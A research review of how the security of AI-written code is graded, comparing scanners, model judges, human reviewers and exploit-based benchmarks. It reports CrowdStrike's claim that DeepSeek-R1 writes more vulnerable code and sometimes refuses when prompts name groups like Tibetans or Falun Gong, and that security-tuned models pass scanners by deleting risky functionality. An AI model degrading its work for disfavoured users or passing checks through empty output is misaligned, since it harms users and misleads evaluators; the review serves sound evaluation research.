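Combining several scanners reduces either false alarms or missed flaws, but increases the other. When Firouzi and Ghafari counted a program as insecure only if both scanners flagged it, 76% of the alarms were correct, but they caught just 30% of the insecure programs. Counting a program as insecure if any scanner flags it catches more flaws but adds more false alarms.

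*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) used Bandit and Semgrep on 4,152 programs from six models and counted a program as insecure if either scanner flagged it. That rule marked 515 programs (12.4%) as insecure. Requiring both scanners to agree would have given 363 (8.7%).

The programs came from nine tasks, each aimed at a different weakness, but the scanners flagged programs from only three. To check whether the other six tasks had really produced no flaws, the two authors read 15 programs from each and judged 24 of the 90 vulnerable, including 14 from the cross-site scripting task and 7 from the weak-cryptography task. If these 90 programs are typical of the six tasks and every scanner alarm was correct, about 30% of all the programs were vulnerable, well over twice the reported figure.

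### How much an alarm reveals

Lunghi and colleagues compared the alarms from Semgrep and Bandit with independent verdicts on three sets of Python tasks. The verdicts came from security tests for SecEvalPlus, real attacks for BaxBench and a model judge for RiskyPy. These are the results for working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash:

| Task set | Insecure programs | Flagged programs | Share of flagged programs that were insecure | Share of insecure programs that the scanners flagged |
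|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62% | 3.5% | 75% | 4% |
| BaxBench | 41% | 34% | 39% | 32% |
| RiskyPy | 45% | 90% | 48% | 94% |

A scanner's alarm is informative only if flagged programs are insecure more often than programs in general. On BaxBench, flagged programs were insecure slightly less often than programs in general. RiskyPy selected tasks whose solutions trigger alarms, and the scanners flagged nearly every program, secure or not. On SecEvalPlus, flagged programs were more likely to have a real flaw, but only about 12 of the 347 programs were flagged.

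The flagged share was about one eighteenth of the true rate on SecEvalPlus and twice the true rate on RiskyPy. No single correction factor could fix both figures, so researchers can't use a scanner's error on one task set to correct its results on another.

Scanner errors may be especially large for methods that try to make models write secure code. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports that static analysers overestimated the security of such methods by 7 to 21 times. Since a scanner can pass at most 100% of programs, the true share of secure programs was at most about 14% where the factor was 7, and below 5% where it was 21. Missed flaws are probably only part of the explanation, since a scanner can pass a program that does nothing, and between 37% and 60% of the "secure" outputs did not work.

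Lunghi and colleagues also measured the effect of using the same scanner to guide the model and grade the result, as SecureForge did with Semgrep. They ran Semgrep while DeepSeek was writing and gave the model each alarm so that it could rewrite the flagged code. On RiskyPy, the share of programs that worked and raised no alarm rose from 10% to 57%. The share that worked and that the model judge rated secure rose much less, from 53% to 64%. Across 12 comparisons on this task set, the alarm-based measure improved significantly every time, but the judge-based measure did so in only two.

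### Instructions for a model judge

A model judge doesn't need a list of dangerous calls and can take context into account, so it could in principle detect a missing permission check. But *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of model judges in software engineering, concludes from earlier work that their verdicts depend on the choice of model, the task format and the wording of the prompt.

Researchers first have to choose between a yes-or-no answer and a score. A score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst, can separate a minor fault from a severe one, but researchers then need a cut-off to report the percentage of programs that are insecure. If ten programs score 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, then 60% are insecure with a cut-off of 3, but only 30% with a cut-off of 4.

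The judge also needs a rubric, the criteria for its verdict. Under a general rubric, the judge rates how secure the code is and must decide what matters. A task-specific rubric lists particular things to check, such as whether the database query passes the user's text as a parameter. Specific checks are easier to apply consistently and easier for a person to verify, but the judge may overlook every other flaw.

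Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, chose specific questions for their benchmark, CoV-Eval. It builds on Pearce and colleagues' 54 main scenarios, so the judge can be told which weakness to look for in each program. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to be the judge and called it VC-Judge. This table compares it with other graders on programs for the original scenarios:

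| Grader | Agreement with human experts | Error in the share marked secure |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 63% | 34 points too high |
| CyberSecEval's scanner | 59% | 40 points too high |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 13 points too low |
| GPT-4-turbo | 76% | 13 points too low |
| VC-Judge | 78% | 1 point too high |

As in Dai and colleagues' sample, the scanners were too lenient and the untrained judges too strict. But the judges agreed with people far more often here, probably partly because they were asked specific questions. On a second, more complex set of tasks, GPT-4-turbo disagreed with the experts on more than a quarter of the programs, yet its total matched theirs exactly because its errors again cancelled out.

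VC-Judge's lead may come partly from being tested on programs it was trained on. Its training data included 216 hand-labelled programs from the same benchmark, and the percentages in the table are consistent with a test on 216 programs. On the more complex tasks, it beat GPT-4-turbo by less than two points.

Mou and colleagues also conclude that most models are good at identifying vulnerable code, but their test can't support this because it hardly measures whether models recognise sound code, as a useful judge must. Two models detected 100% of the vulnerable programs and had an F1 score of 94.64. F1 combines the share of flaws caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The scores fit a test set in which 477 of 531 programs were vulnerable. On such a set, a model that answered "vulnerable" every time would also get 94.64, slightly above GPT-4o's 94.62.

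Damie and colleagues object to model judges on principle, because these benchmarks are meant to test whether language models can be trusted with security. The objection is strongest when the judge and the tested model are likely to miss the same flaws. It is weaker for specific questions, since checking code for a named flaw is easier than avoiding the flaw without a reminder. Researchers can test the judge by comparing its verdicts with a person's, as one prominent study did.

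### CrowdStrike and the political triggers

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when the prompt mentions topics that are politically sensitive in China. The researchers used 50 coding tasks in ten security categories. They added phrases to the system prompt that had nothing to do with the task, such as a statement that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, which gave 30,250 responses.

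With no added phrase, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt stated that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though by these figures it is 43%. CrowdStrike also reports that mentioning Falun Gong or the Uyghurs made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases.

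In a follow-up, R1 built a web application for a Uyghur community group. The application had a sign-up page and hashed passwords properly, but anyone could open the administrator's panel without logging in. The flaws were severe each time CrowdStrike repeated the test, but milder when it requested a website for a football fan club instead. CrowdStrike does not claim to know the cause, but suggests that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line may have taught the model to associate these groups with something negative and unintentionally made its code for them less secure.

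A model judge scored every response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, one person scored 85 randomly selected responses using the same criteria. Measured against that person's scores, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. Few of the studies described so far checked their grader this directly.

However, the check's scores imply that the person considered at least 31 of the 85 responses (36%) vulnerable, nearly twice the baseline. This follows from the usual definition of F1, given a score of 0.89 and an accuracy of 91%, which means eight errors. The sample may have included weaker models and prompts with triggers, or the check may have used a lower cut-off than the published rates, which CrowdStrike describes as rates of severe vulnerabilities.

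Random errors by the judge would not create a difference between prompts, because they would affect both sides of the comparison. To create one, the judge would have to treat politically sensitive code differently, for example because the code's comments mention Tibet. CrowdStrike doesn't report whether the judge could see the added phrase.

A more serious concern is that the Tibet result could be due to chance. It amounts to 68 vulnerable responses out of 250, against about 48 for the baseline if that also had 250 responses. If the responses were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so 120 phrases compared against one baseline would be expected to produce three or four such gaps even if no phrase had any effect. The evidence is weaker still because five answers to the same task are not fully independent. CrowdStrike states that several triggers had statistically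 significant effects but did not publish the tests. A consistent pattern across many prompts about Tibet would be much stronger evidence than one large gap, though the company did not publish the rates for most of the prompts either.

It also did not publish the 50 tasks, the judge's instructions, the model behind the judge, the cut-off or the generated code. In September 2025 press coverage, The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reported a baseline of about 23%, and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported 42.1% for requests on behalf of the Islamic State. Those figures may describe a different set of prompts, but the November report does not explain why the baseline changed.

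### The attempted replication

Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried to reproduce the effect in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. Their first test followed CrowdStrike's method as closely as the published details allowed.

| | CrowdStrike | Replication, first test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 20 |
| Versions of the system prompt | 121 | 3 (two triggers and a control) |
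| Responses per version | 250 | 100 |
| Judge's scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Score that counts as vulnerable | Unpublished | 3 or more |
| Rate without a trigger | 19% | 85% |
| Effect of triggers | Up to 27.2% in the Tibet example | No noticeable difference |

The researchers then ran three other tests. They replaced the score with a yes-or-no question written for each task. They checked whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general. They also ran the triggers on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a later version of Meta's benchmark, which uses static analysis and so does not depend on a judge's prompt. None of these tests showed a noticeable effect on R1's code.

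The 85% baseline is the most striking difference. In the discussion below *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a web developer suspected that the tasks were too hard or that the grader was flagging secure code. After reading the responses, the developer concluded that R1's code really was that insecure. So both baselines could be roughly correct for different tasks and cut-offs.

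The 85% baseline leaves little room for an increase. If a trigger raised the odds of a flaw by the same factor as in CrowdStrike's Tibet example, the rate would rise to only about 90%. The sample was also small. Even with a baseline of 19%, a test with 100 responses per version would detect a true rise to 27% less than a third of the time. The CyberSecEval test had more samples, but a scanner would probably miss flaws like the unprotected administrator's panel.

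The replication is therefore weak evidence against the effect. The researchers acknowledge that they have no security background and that missing details of CrowdStrike's design may explain their result. CrowdStrike's evidence is also incomplete, because nobody outside the company can check its grading or see how the other triggers performed. Neither study establishes whether the effect is real.

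In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran added irrelevant details about industries such as nuclear power and health care to their prompts. The scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those from prompts with a full industry setting, a difference that was not statistically significant. None of the settings was politically sensitive in China, so this result does not contradict CrowdStrike's.

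In this study, the scanners flagged only 1.8% of DeepSeek-R1's programs. R1 returned code for just 43% of the prompts, perhaps because the researchers limited each response to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) and R1 can use many of them on reasoning before it writes code. Three studies have put DeepSeek-R1's flaw rate at 1.8%, 19% and 85%.

### When reviewers disagree

Researchers usually treat human review as the standard for judging scanners and models, but human reviewers also disagree with each other. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineering experts, with seven and eight years of experience, to label the same 50 RiskyPy programs. One marked 20 programs insecure (40%) and the other marked 33 (66%), so the choice of reviewer could change the measured rate by 26 percentage points. The same expert was stricter in 15 of their 17 disagreements.

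Studies often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. The two experts had a kappa of 0.36.

The model judge in that study, GPT-5.1, agreed with one expert on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, more often than the experts agreed with each other. This makes it a reasonable substitute for either expert but doesn't show that its judgments are correct. The experts agreed with each other on 33 programs, and the judge agreed with them on 28 of those.

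Reviewers tend to agree more when the question is narrower. The experts had to decide whether a program contained any vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task, which leaves a lot to judgement. The *SecDrift* reviewers considered one weakness per task and agreed on 83% of the programs, with a kappa of 0.62. They disagreed mostly about cross-site scripting and weak cryptography. One disputed program hashed passwords with a salt but used a fast algorithm, which is better than no protection but falls short of current advice.

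Firouzi and Ghafari's two reviewers also looked for one weakness per program. One read all 1,080 programs and the other read 108. They reached a kappa of 0.94, but the paper does not make clear whether this was measured before or after they discussed their disagreements and took the unresolved ones to a faculty expert.

Some researchers save time by reviewing only the programs that a scanner has flagged. This removes false alarms but cannot recover flaws the scanner missed, so it can only lower the measured rate. In Dai and colleagues' sample, both of CodeQL's alarms were correct, so reviewing them would have changed nothing, and the 19 insecure programs it missed would still have passed.

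### Severity thresholds and limits on findings

Scanners rate the severity of each finding, and researchers decide how severe a finding must be to count. Lunghi and colleagues counted Bandit's alarms only if both their severity and the scanner's confidence were at least medium, while Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran counted any finding. This choice can greatly change the measured rate. In the study of Rust encryption, counting only critical findings would have reduced the rate from 57% to 3.6%.

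A high severity threshold makes the remaining findings more meaningful, but it relies on severity ratings that don't account for where the code runs. The same flaw is more dangerous in a public web server than in a script on one person's computer.

Limits on the number of findings cause a different problem. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for three office automation scripts each. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, review the nine scripts for common vulnerabilities and list at most five per script. It returned 45 findings, so every script reached the limit.

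The count therefore can't show whether one script was worse than another, because a script with five flaws and a script with 30 would both have scored five. The request may also have encouraged the reviewer to fill the list with minor points. After removing duplicates, Kahn and Hastings had 17 kinds of finding. These ranged from server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes a program fetch addresses on a private network, to code that the program never runs.

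Kahn and Hastings conclude that every script contained exploitable vulnerabilities and that no model was safer than the others. They did not confirm the findings by hand or try to exploit them, so the first conclusion rests entirely on Claude Code's judgement. The second follows largely from the limit of five findings per script. Each model's three scripts had 15 findings in total, so the models could differ only in how serious the findings were and how many were duplicates. ChatGPT's scripts had 13 kinds of finding, Copilot's had 14 and Gemini's had 12.

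## Grading by running the code: functional tests and exploits

A grader can run a program, use it as an ordinary user would, and then attack it. The verdict then depends on observed results, such as whether the attack retrieved a secret file, rather than on a reading of the code.

### From source code to verdict

In BaxBench, for example, a benchmark by Vero and colleagues, the prompt specifies which language and packages the model may use. The grader puts the finished code into a Docker container, an isolated environment that is identical for every program, and starts the server there. It sends normal requests, compares the replies with the specification, and also runs attacks. Some attacks use only requests that any visitor could send, while others look inside the container afterwards for flaws such as passwords stored as plain text.

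A well-designed attack leaves evidence that is hard to dispute. For example, *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for path traversal in which the grader puts a random string in a file that visitors should not be able to reach. If the string appears in a reply, the program must have read that file.

| Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
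| Functional tests pass | The program gave the right results on these inputs | Whether it works on others |
| A functional test fails | Something is wrong | Whether the fault lies in the program, the installation or the test |
| An attack succeeds | The program has a flaw, if the test is sound | How likely anyone is to find and use it |
| Every attack fails | These attacks did not work | Whether a different attack would |

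Suppose 60 of 100 programs work and withstand five attacks. A sixth attack may break some of those 60, but any program that an earlier attack broke still fails. Adding attacks can therefore lower the score but never raise it, and Vero and colleagues call their measured security an upper bound.

The bound holds only if the tests are correct. If an attack test flags a secure program or a functional test rejects a working one, the score drops and can fall below the true figure. Published benchmarks have contained both kinds of error.

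### CWEval's paired tests

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) built *CWEVAL* because they considered the task descriptions in existing benchmarks poor. SecurityEval often describes a task in one sentence, which leaves even a human reader unsure what the program should do. Nobody can write proper functional tests for such vague tasks, so a program that does nothing may count as secure. The team also reran CyberSecEval's scanner on the 1,916 code fragments behind that benchmark's tasks, and the scanner flagged only 562 (29%) again.

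CWEval has 119 tasks in five languages, covering 31 types of weakness. Each task description gives the exact inputs and outputs, and sometimes examples. Where necessary, it includes details that show the risk, such as that a web address comes from a user, but it avoids words such as "safe" that would hint at the test.

Every task also comes with a secure solution and at least one insecure solution. All of them must pass the functional tests, but only the secure one may pass the security tests. This requirement checks the tests and shows that a programmer can avoid the flaw without losing any required function.

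The security tests check the effects of running the code. A time limit catches programs that hostile input can stall. For C, the grader compiles the program with AddressSanitizer, which reports forbidden memory access while the program runs.

These are some of the results for single attempts by 2024 models:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 47% |
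| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 27% |

Running both kinds of test on the same program also exposed a problem with SafeCoder, a method for training models to write safer code. Its developers had tested function and security on separate sets of tasks and found safer code with no loss of function. On CWEval, SafeCoder training cut the share of CodeLlama 7B's programs that worked from 31% to 15%, and the share that were both working and secure from 14% to 7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations. A general coding test would not reveal this, because its tasks rarely need such operations.

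### BaxBench's attacks and results

CWEval's tasks mostly require single functions, while BaxBench's require whole servers. Apart from the checks inside the container, BaxBench's tests use only each server's published interface, so the same tests work in all 14 frameworks and six programming languages.

Security experts wrote the attacks. They started from a list of suspected flaws and refined it by studying solutions written by GPT-4o and by people, partly using a commercial scanner. The attacks cover 13 types of weakness, with an average of 3.3 per application.

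The Calculator task shows why functional tests are not enough. The server receives an arithmetic expression as text and returns the answer. The shortest solution passes the text to the language's `eval` function, which runs it as code. This answers every expression correctly, but it also lets a visitor run other commands on the server.

In the original 2025 results, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of programs that worked (60%), and o3-mini had the highest share that both worked and withstood every attack (35%). Attacks broke about half of the working programs.

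Newer models do much better. Von Arx and colleagues report that 81% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs worked and 60% also withstood the expert-written attacks. With a general security reminder, 70% did both. The comparison with 2025 slightly exaggerates the progress, because the team left out attacks that exhaust a server's memory and corrected two functional tests. Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, so today's best models may well score higher.

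Working as an agent had mixed effects. When the team told agents to write their own functional and security tests, GPT-5's score rose from 52% to 59%, but Sonnet 4.5's fell from 70% to 54%.

### Attacks written by a model

Writing one BaxBench scenario takes an expert about three hours. AutoBaxBuilder, a system by von Arx and colleagues, reduces this to a 15-minute check and costs less than $4 per scenario in model fees.

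GPT-5 invents an application and has four models write sample solutions. It then writes functional tests and runs them on the samples. When a test fails, either the test or the sample could be wrong, so GPT-5 compares results across all the samples before changing anything.

For each suspected weakness, GPT-5 writes an attack and tries it on a sample. It then writes a second version of the sample, removing the weakness if present or adding it if absent. For this step, it gets a description of the weakness but not the attack code. The system keeps the attack only if it succeeds on the insecure version and fails on the secure one. This is the same as CWEval's check with paired solutions, except that a model decides which version is secure.

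The team ran the generated tests and the experts' tests on the same programs for BaxBench's 28 scenarios. The functional test results matched for 81% of the programs, but the generated attacks broke more than twice as many working programs as the experts' attacks did. Sonnet 4.5's score for working and secure programs was 60% with the experts' attacks and 44% with the generated ones.

Some of the difference comes from flaws the experts did not test for. In the FileSearch task, the experts checked whether a visitor could read files outside the permitted folder. AutoBaxBuilder also checked for command injection, because some programs run a command-line tool to do the search. In other tasks, it tried more variants of the same attack than the experts did.

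Vero and colleagues accept that tests can leave parts of a program unexplored, but consider this less important for BaxBench because the experts derived their attacks directly from each application's specification. The generated tests weaken this argument, since they suggest that the experts still missed many flaws. The 60% was a loose upper bound, and the 44% may be one too. In 164 of the 2,227 programs that worked under both sets of tests, the generated attacks missed flaws that the experts had caught. Many of these programs stored passwords as plain text, and GPT-5 never proposed looking in the database.

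The extra alarms seem to be mostly genuine. One author checked all 71 generated security tests for the BaxBench scenarios and found only one unsound. In a separate review of 12 scenarios, four people, three of them authors, rated 96.8% of the attacks sound. Correcting the others could raise a security score by at most about eight percentage points, not the 3.2 given in the paper, because a scenario has about two and a half security tests on average and a single unsound one can fail every program.

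The reviewers found it much harder to judge whether the attacks were thorough enough. They rated 71% of the attacks as having high coverage, but agreed with each other on only 23%. There is no accepted standard for how many attacks a program should withstand to count as secure.

The ranking of models with similar scores can also depend on which code samples are used to develop the tests. With tests developed on Python samples, Sonnet 4.5 scored 44% and Gemini 3 Pro 43%. When AutoBaxBuilder developed the tests on Go samples instead, Gemini led by 52% to 48%. The overall order was stable, as the paper says, but first place changed.

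The team also used the system to create AutoBaxBench, which has 40 new scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 36% of its programs both working and secure overall, and 25% on the ten hardest scenarios.

### DualGauge and the missing interface

*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) automates running the tests and judging the results, but only part of the test writing. For each of 307 tasks, language models proposed functional and security tests, and people checked, merged and extended them. An agent then installs and starts each generated program. It is allowed to add a missing package or correct the start command, but not to repair the program.

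A language model, GPT-5 nano, gives the security verdict using the code, its output and a record of which lines ran. The team uses a judge because a flaw may not show in the output alone. In their example, two programs receive a request for a forbidden file, and both return nothing. One rejected the request, but the other tried to open the file and failed, so it might have returned the contents on a machine where the file existed.

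This brings back some of the uncertainty of model judges, though the question of whether a particular attack succeeded is narrower than in most studies that use them. On 307 hand-labelled cases, half functional and half security, the judge had an F1 score of 0.895. Two larger models did about equally well. Agreement was weaker for code injection and SQL injection, but there were only five or six cases of each.

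Patir and colleagues found very low scores. Among ten models without agent tools, GPT-5 did best in Python:

| GPT-5 in Python | Passed |
|---|---|
| Individual functional tests | 73% |
| Individual security tests | 73% |
| All functional tests for a task | 39% |
| All security tests for a task | 35% |
| All tests of both kinds | 15% |

The model passes nearly three quarters of each kind of test, but a program counts only if it passes every test. The functional and security results also appear almost unrelated. If they were fully independent, about 13% of the programs would pass both sets of tests.

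Part of the explanation is that the prompts describe what a program should do but don't specify its interface. In a sample of 15 functional failures, 14 programs failed because of the form of their output rather than a wrong calculation. Some wrapped the answer in an unexpected format, and others offered a command-line tool where the tests expected a web service. Patir and colleagues left these details out so that the same task would suit any language. But the omission resembles the vagueness that Peng and colleagues criticised, and it makes 15% a poor estimate of how often GPT-5 writes usable, secure code for someone who specifies the interface.

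### Three conditions in SecureVibeBench

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *SecureVibeBench* from vulnerabilities that programmers had introduced into real C and C++ projects. They collected 4,993 known vulnerabilities and tried to find the code change that introduced each one. To confirm that a change was responsible, they checked that an attack failed on the code just before it and worked on the code just after it. After this and further checks, 105 tasks remained, all about memory safety.

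The agent receives the project as it was just before the mistake, along with a description of the feature that the programmer was adding. Its solution has to meet three conditions:

- It behaves like the programmer's version on the project's own functional tests.
- The attack on the original vulnerability fails.
- The scanner Semgrep finds no new security problem.

The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, met the first condition in 46.7% of tasks and all three in 23.8%.

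On average over 15 combinations of agent and model, 16.5% of the solutions would have passed without the third condition, the scanner check, and 11.6% passed with it. The scanner therefore removed about three in ten of the solutions that had passed everything else.

This condition makes sense because the attack covers only one known vulnerability and an agent may introduce another. But the scanner is unreliable. Chen and colleagues checked 120 flagged pieces of code by hand and judged about half harmless, 11% definitely vulnerable, and the rest risky in some circumstances. They fairly call flagged solutions "suspicious" rather than vulnerable, but still exclude them from the headline score. If half of the alarms on otherwise successful solutions were false, the average without those false alarms would be about 14%.

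The suspicious share would have fallen by about half, from 4.9% to 2.6%, if alarms that the programmer's own solution also triggered had been excluded.

### Current agents on real vulnerabilities

The most recent results are in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks by removing the affected functions, the affected files or a larger part of the project. The prompts don't mention security. Six agents with current models completed 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, wrote working, secure code for only 25.1% of them.

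The team reran four of the models with one added sentence asking for secure code:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 25% | 88% | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89% | 22% | 92% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% | 21% | 88% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 18% | 70% | 19% |

A general security reminder helped three of the four models far more than it had helped most models in BaxBench's 2025 test, and their code still worked almost as well. So a large part of the low score reflects what these models do when the prompt doesn't mention security.

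The choice of tasks also affects the results. Every task contains a mistake that real programmers made, and the team favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects. Agents did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts worked and were secure, and worst on flaws that depend on an unstated policy. When the code had to decide which data a reply may reveal, 0.7% of attempts worked and were secure.

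Some scores seem to be lower because the models had memorized the original code. Security experts reviewed 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's published code, including the vulnerability.

Several authors work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and task descriptions. Its score was in the middle of the six, so any advantage was probably small.

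### Where tests fail

Tests take so much work to prepare that most of these benchmarks are small. The top score on SecureVibeBench, 23.8%, represents 25 of 105 tasks, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 33%. The runner-up's 19.0% falls inside that range, and the team ran each combination only once. BaxBench is larger, with 392 tasks, but they all come from 28 applications, so one badly designed application affects 14 tasks.

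Some weaknesses are hard to demonstrate from outside. A server that signs its login tokens with a predictable key behaves like one with a random key, and an attack will succeed only if the tester guesses the key. Inspecting the container can help testers check how passwords are stored, but whether a key is predictable may depend on how the program created it, which is often obvious from reading the code.

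Memory exhaustion poses a different problem, since any server uses more memory when it receives more requests. BaxBench usually tests whether a small request can consume a lot of memory. AutoBaxBuilder's tests often just sent many requests at the same time, which administrators normally handle outside the application. In the review of 12 scenarios, at least one reviewer rejected every test of this kind.

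Faulty functional tests can distort results as much as weak attacks. While comparing the two sets of tests, von Arx and colleagues found that one BaxBench test confused seconds with milliseconds and failed nearly every correct animation program. Another sent e-mails that broke the official format, so programs that followed the standard rejected them. AutoBaxBuilder also generated a faulty test for BaxBench's Login task because the specification was ambiguous. The test expected users to be logged in before they could register. Only three Login programs passed the generated functional tests, compared with 33 to 222 for each of the other scenarios.

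A security test can also run the program and still measure the wrong thing. Many of the ready-made tests that Wu and colleagues started with searched the source code for particular text, so a vulnerable program could pass some of them if a comment was added. They had the tests rewritten, then checked the new versions on vulnerable programs that contained the whole fix as comments. They also point to a test in SusVibes, the set of 186 tasks introduced by *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), that checks for a call to a protective function. A program that prevented the attack in another way could fail that test.

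Code can also look secure when the agent has done nothing. Wu and colleagues ran an agent that changed no files and found eight tasks where it passed a test it should have failed, mostly because the server never started, so no attack could succeed. They removed the seven scenarios involved.

Finally, some attempts count as failures even though there is no way to tell from them whether the model's code would have been secure. Patir and colleagues reviewed 120 failed C++ programs and found that 22 had failed only because the test environment lacked a library, and two because of faults in the system that ran them. In SecureVibeBench, the agent Aider often returned no code because it had loaded more files than the model could read. In Wu and colleagues' test, Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of Claude Fable 5's attempts.

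## Turning verdicts into a rate

To turn verdicts into a percentage, researchers divide one count of programs by another. In October 2026, one test covered 28 programs written by an AI agent. Of all 28, 57% both worked and withstood every attack. Of the programs that worked, 70% withstood every attack. Attacks broke 32% of the programs for which every security test finished.

### One run, several rates

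In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) tested whether coding models write safer programs when given a set of security requirements. In the baseline run, the prompt did not mention security. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, used the Python framework FastAPI to write one program for each of BaxBench's 28 applications. Of these, 23 passed the functional tests, and attacks broke seven of the 23. For six of the 28 programs, at least one security test did not finish.

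| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint rate | working and secure ÷ all attempts | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Secure share of working programs | working and secure ÷ working | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Conditional rate | working and insecure ÷ working | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| Insecure share of assessed programs | insecure ÷ fully assessed | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| Insecure share of all outputs | insecure ÷ all attempts | 7 to 13 of 28 (25–46%) |

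The last row is a range because any of the six programs with unfinished tests could be insecure.

The joint rate is most useful for knowing how often the model delivers usable code. The conditional rate suits someone who has already checked that a program works and wants to know the remaining risk. The joint rate equals the share of programs that work multiplied by the share of those that are secure (82% × 70% = 57%). Some researchers, including Lu and colleagues, report the share of valid programs alongside both rates, so readers can see where a change came from.

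The count of 16 secure programs includes at least one whose security test was unfinished, because only 15 of the 22 fully assessed programs withstood every attack. In another of Farinha's runs, at least six of the 23 programs counted as working and secure also had unfinished security tests.

The choice of rate also affects whether the security requirements seem to have helped. Farinha repeated the run with the requirements, and again with BaxBench's list of the weaknesses that the attacks would target:

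| | No security advice | Requirements | Tested weaknesses listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 23 | 18 | 22 |
| Joint rate | 57% | 54% | 71% |
| Conditional rate | 30% | 17% | 9% |
| Insecure share of assessed programs | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Programs not fully assessed | 6 | 11 | 8 |

The requirements nearly halved the conditional rate, but the joint rate fell slightly because fewer programs worked. Farinha attributes most of these failures to code that was stricter than the tests expected. For example, some programs required passwords of at least eight characters, but the tests tried to register users with the password "pass1". After Farinha replaced such values with ones that follow published standards, the version with requirements had 20 working and secure programs and the baseline had 17. Farinha chose the new values after seeing the results, so this is only weak evidence that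 the requirements help.

A larger test on 59 Python tasks from DualGauge gave similar results. With the requirements, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%, a clear improvement. The joint rate rose from 20% to 31%, which could be due to chance. Farinha wrote both the requirements and the software that delivers them, and so has an interest in the result.

### Empty and broken programs

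A scanner finds no flaws in a program that does nothing. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained with SVEN that had to write a function to check whether a web address responds. The model wrote only comments, which counted as secure.

The usual measure at the time was the SVEN security rate:

secure unique programs ÷ unique programs that compile

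This formula doesn't account for whether a program works, and removing duplicates distorts the result further. If a model writes the same insecure program nine times and a secure one once, removing duplicates leaves one of each. The security rate is then 50%, although a user would get the secure program only 10% of the time. Pearce and colleagues also removed duplicates before calculating their 40% figure.

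Fu and colleagues compared this measure with the joint rate on the same model, CodeGen. SVEN training raised the security rate from about 54% to 72%. The joint rate rose only from 26% to 29%, partly because the share of programs that worked fell by seven points.

Dai and colleagues found a larger gap with GPT-4o on BigCodeBench. CodeQL flagged no flaws in 99% of the programs, but only 38% passed all their unit tests with no alarms from CodeQL, Bearer or Bandit. Only 60% passed their unit tests, so about 60% would have passed both the tests and CodeQL alone. Adding Bearer and Bandit lowered the rate by another 22 points, and some of their alarms were probably false.

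A method that makes code more secure can look worse once the code is also tested for whether it works. Dai and colleagues tested PromSec, which rewrites prompts to get safer code, on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of programs that passed the Bearer scan rose from 64% to 73%, and the share that passed the Bandit scan rose from 75% to 85%. But the share that passed all unit tests fell from 51% to 32%, and the share that was both secure and functional fell from 32% to 24%.

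To see how programs had lost their function, the team examined code from DeepSeek-Coder that originally worked but contained a flaw. SVEN turned 47% of these programs into code that raised no alarm but no longer worked, and PromSec did the same to 43%. In most of these cases, the method had simply removed the risky code:

| Method | Broken programs inspected | Risky code removed |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% |
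| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 68% |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% |

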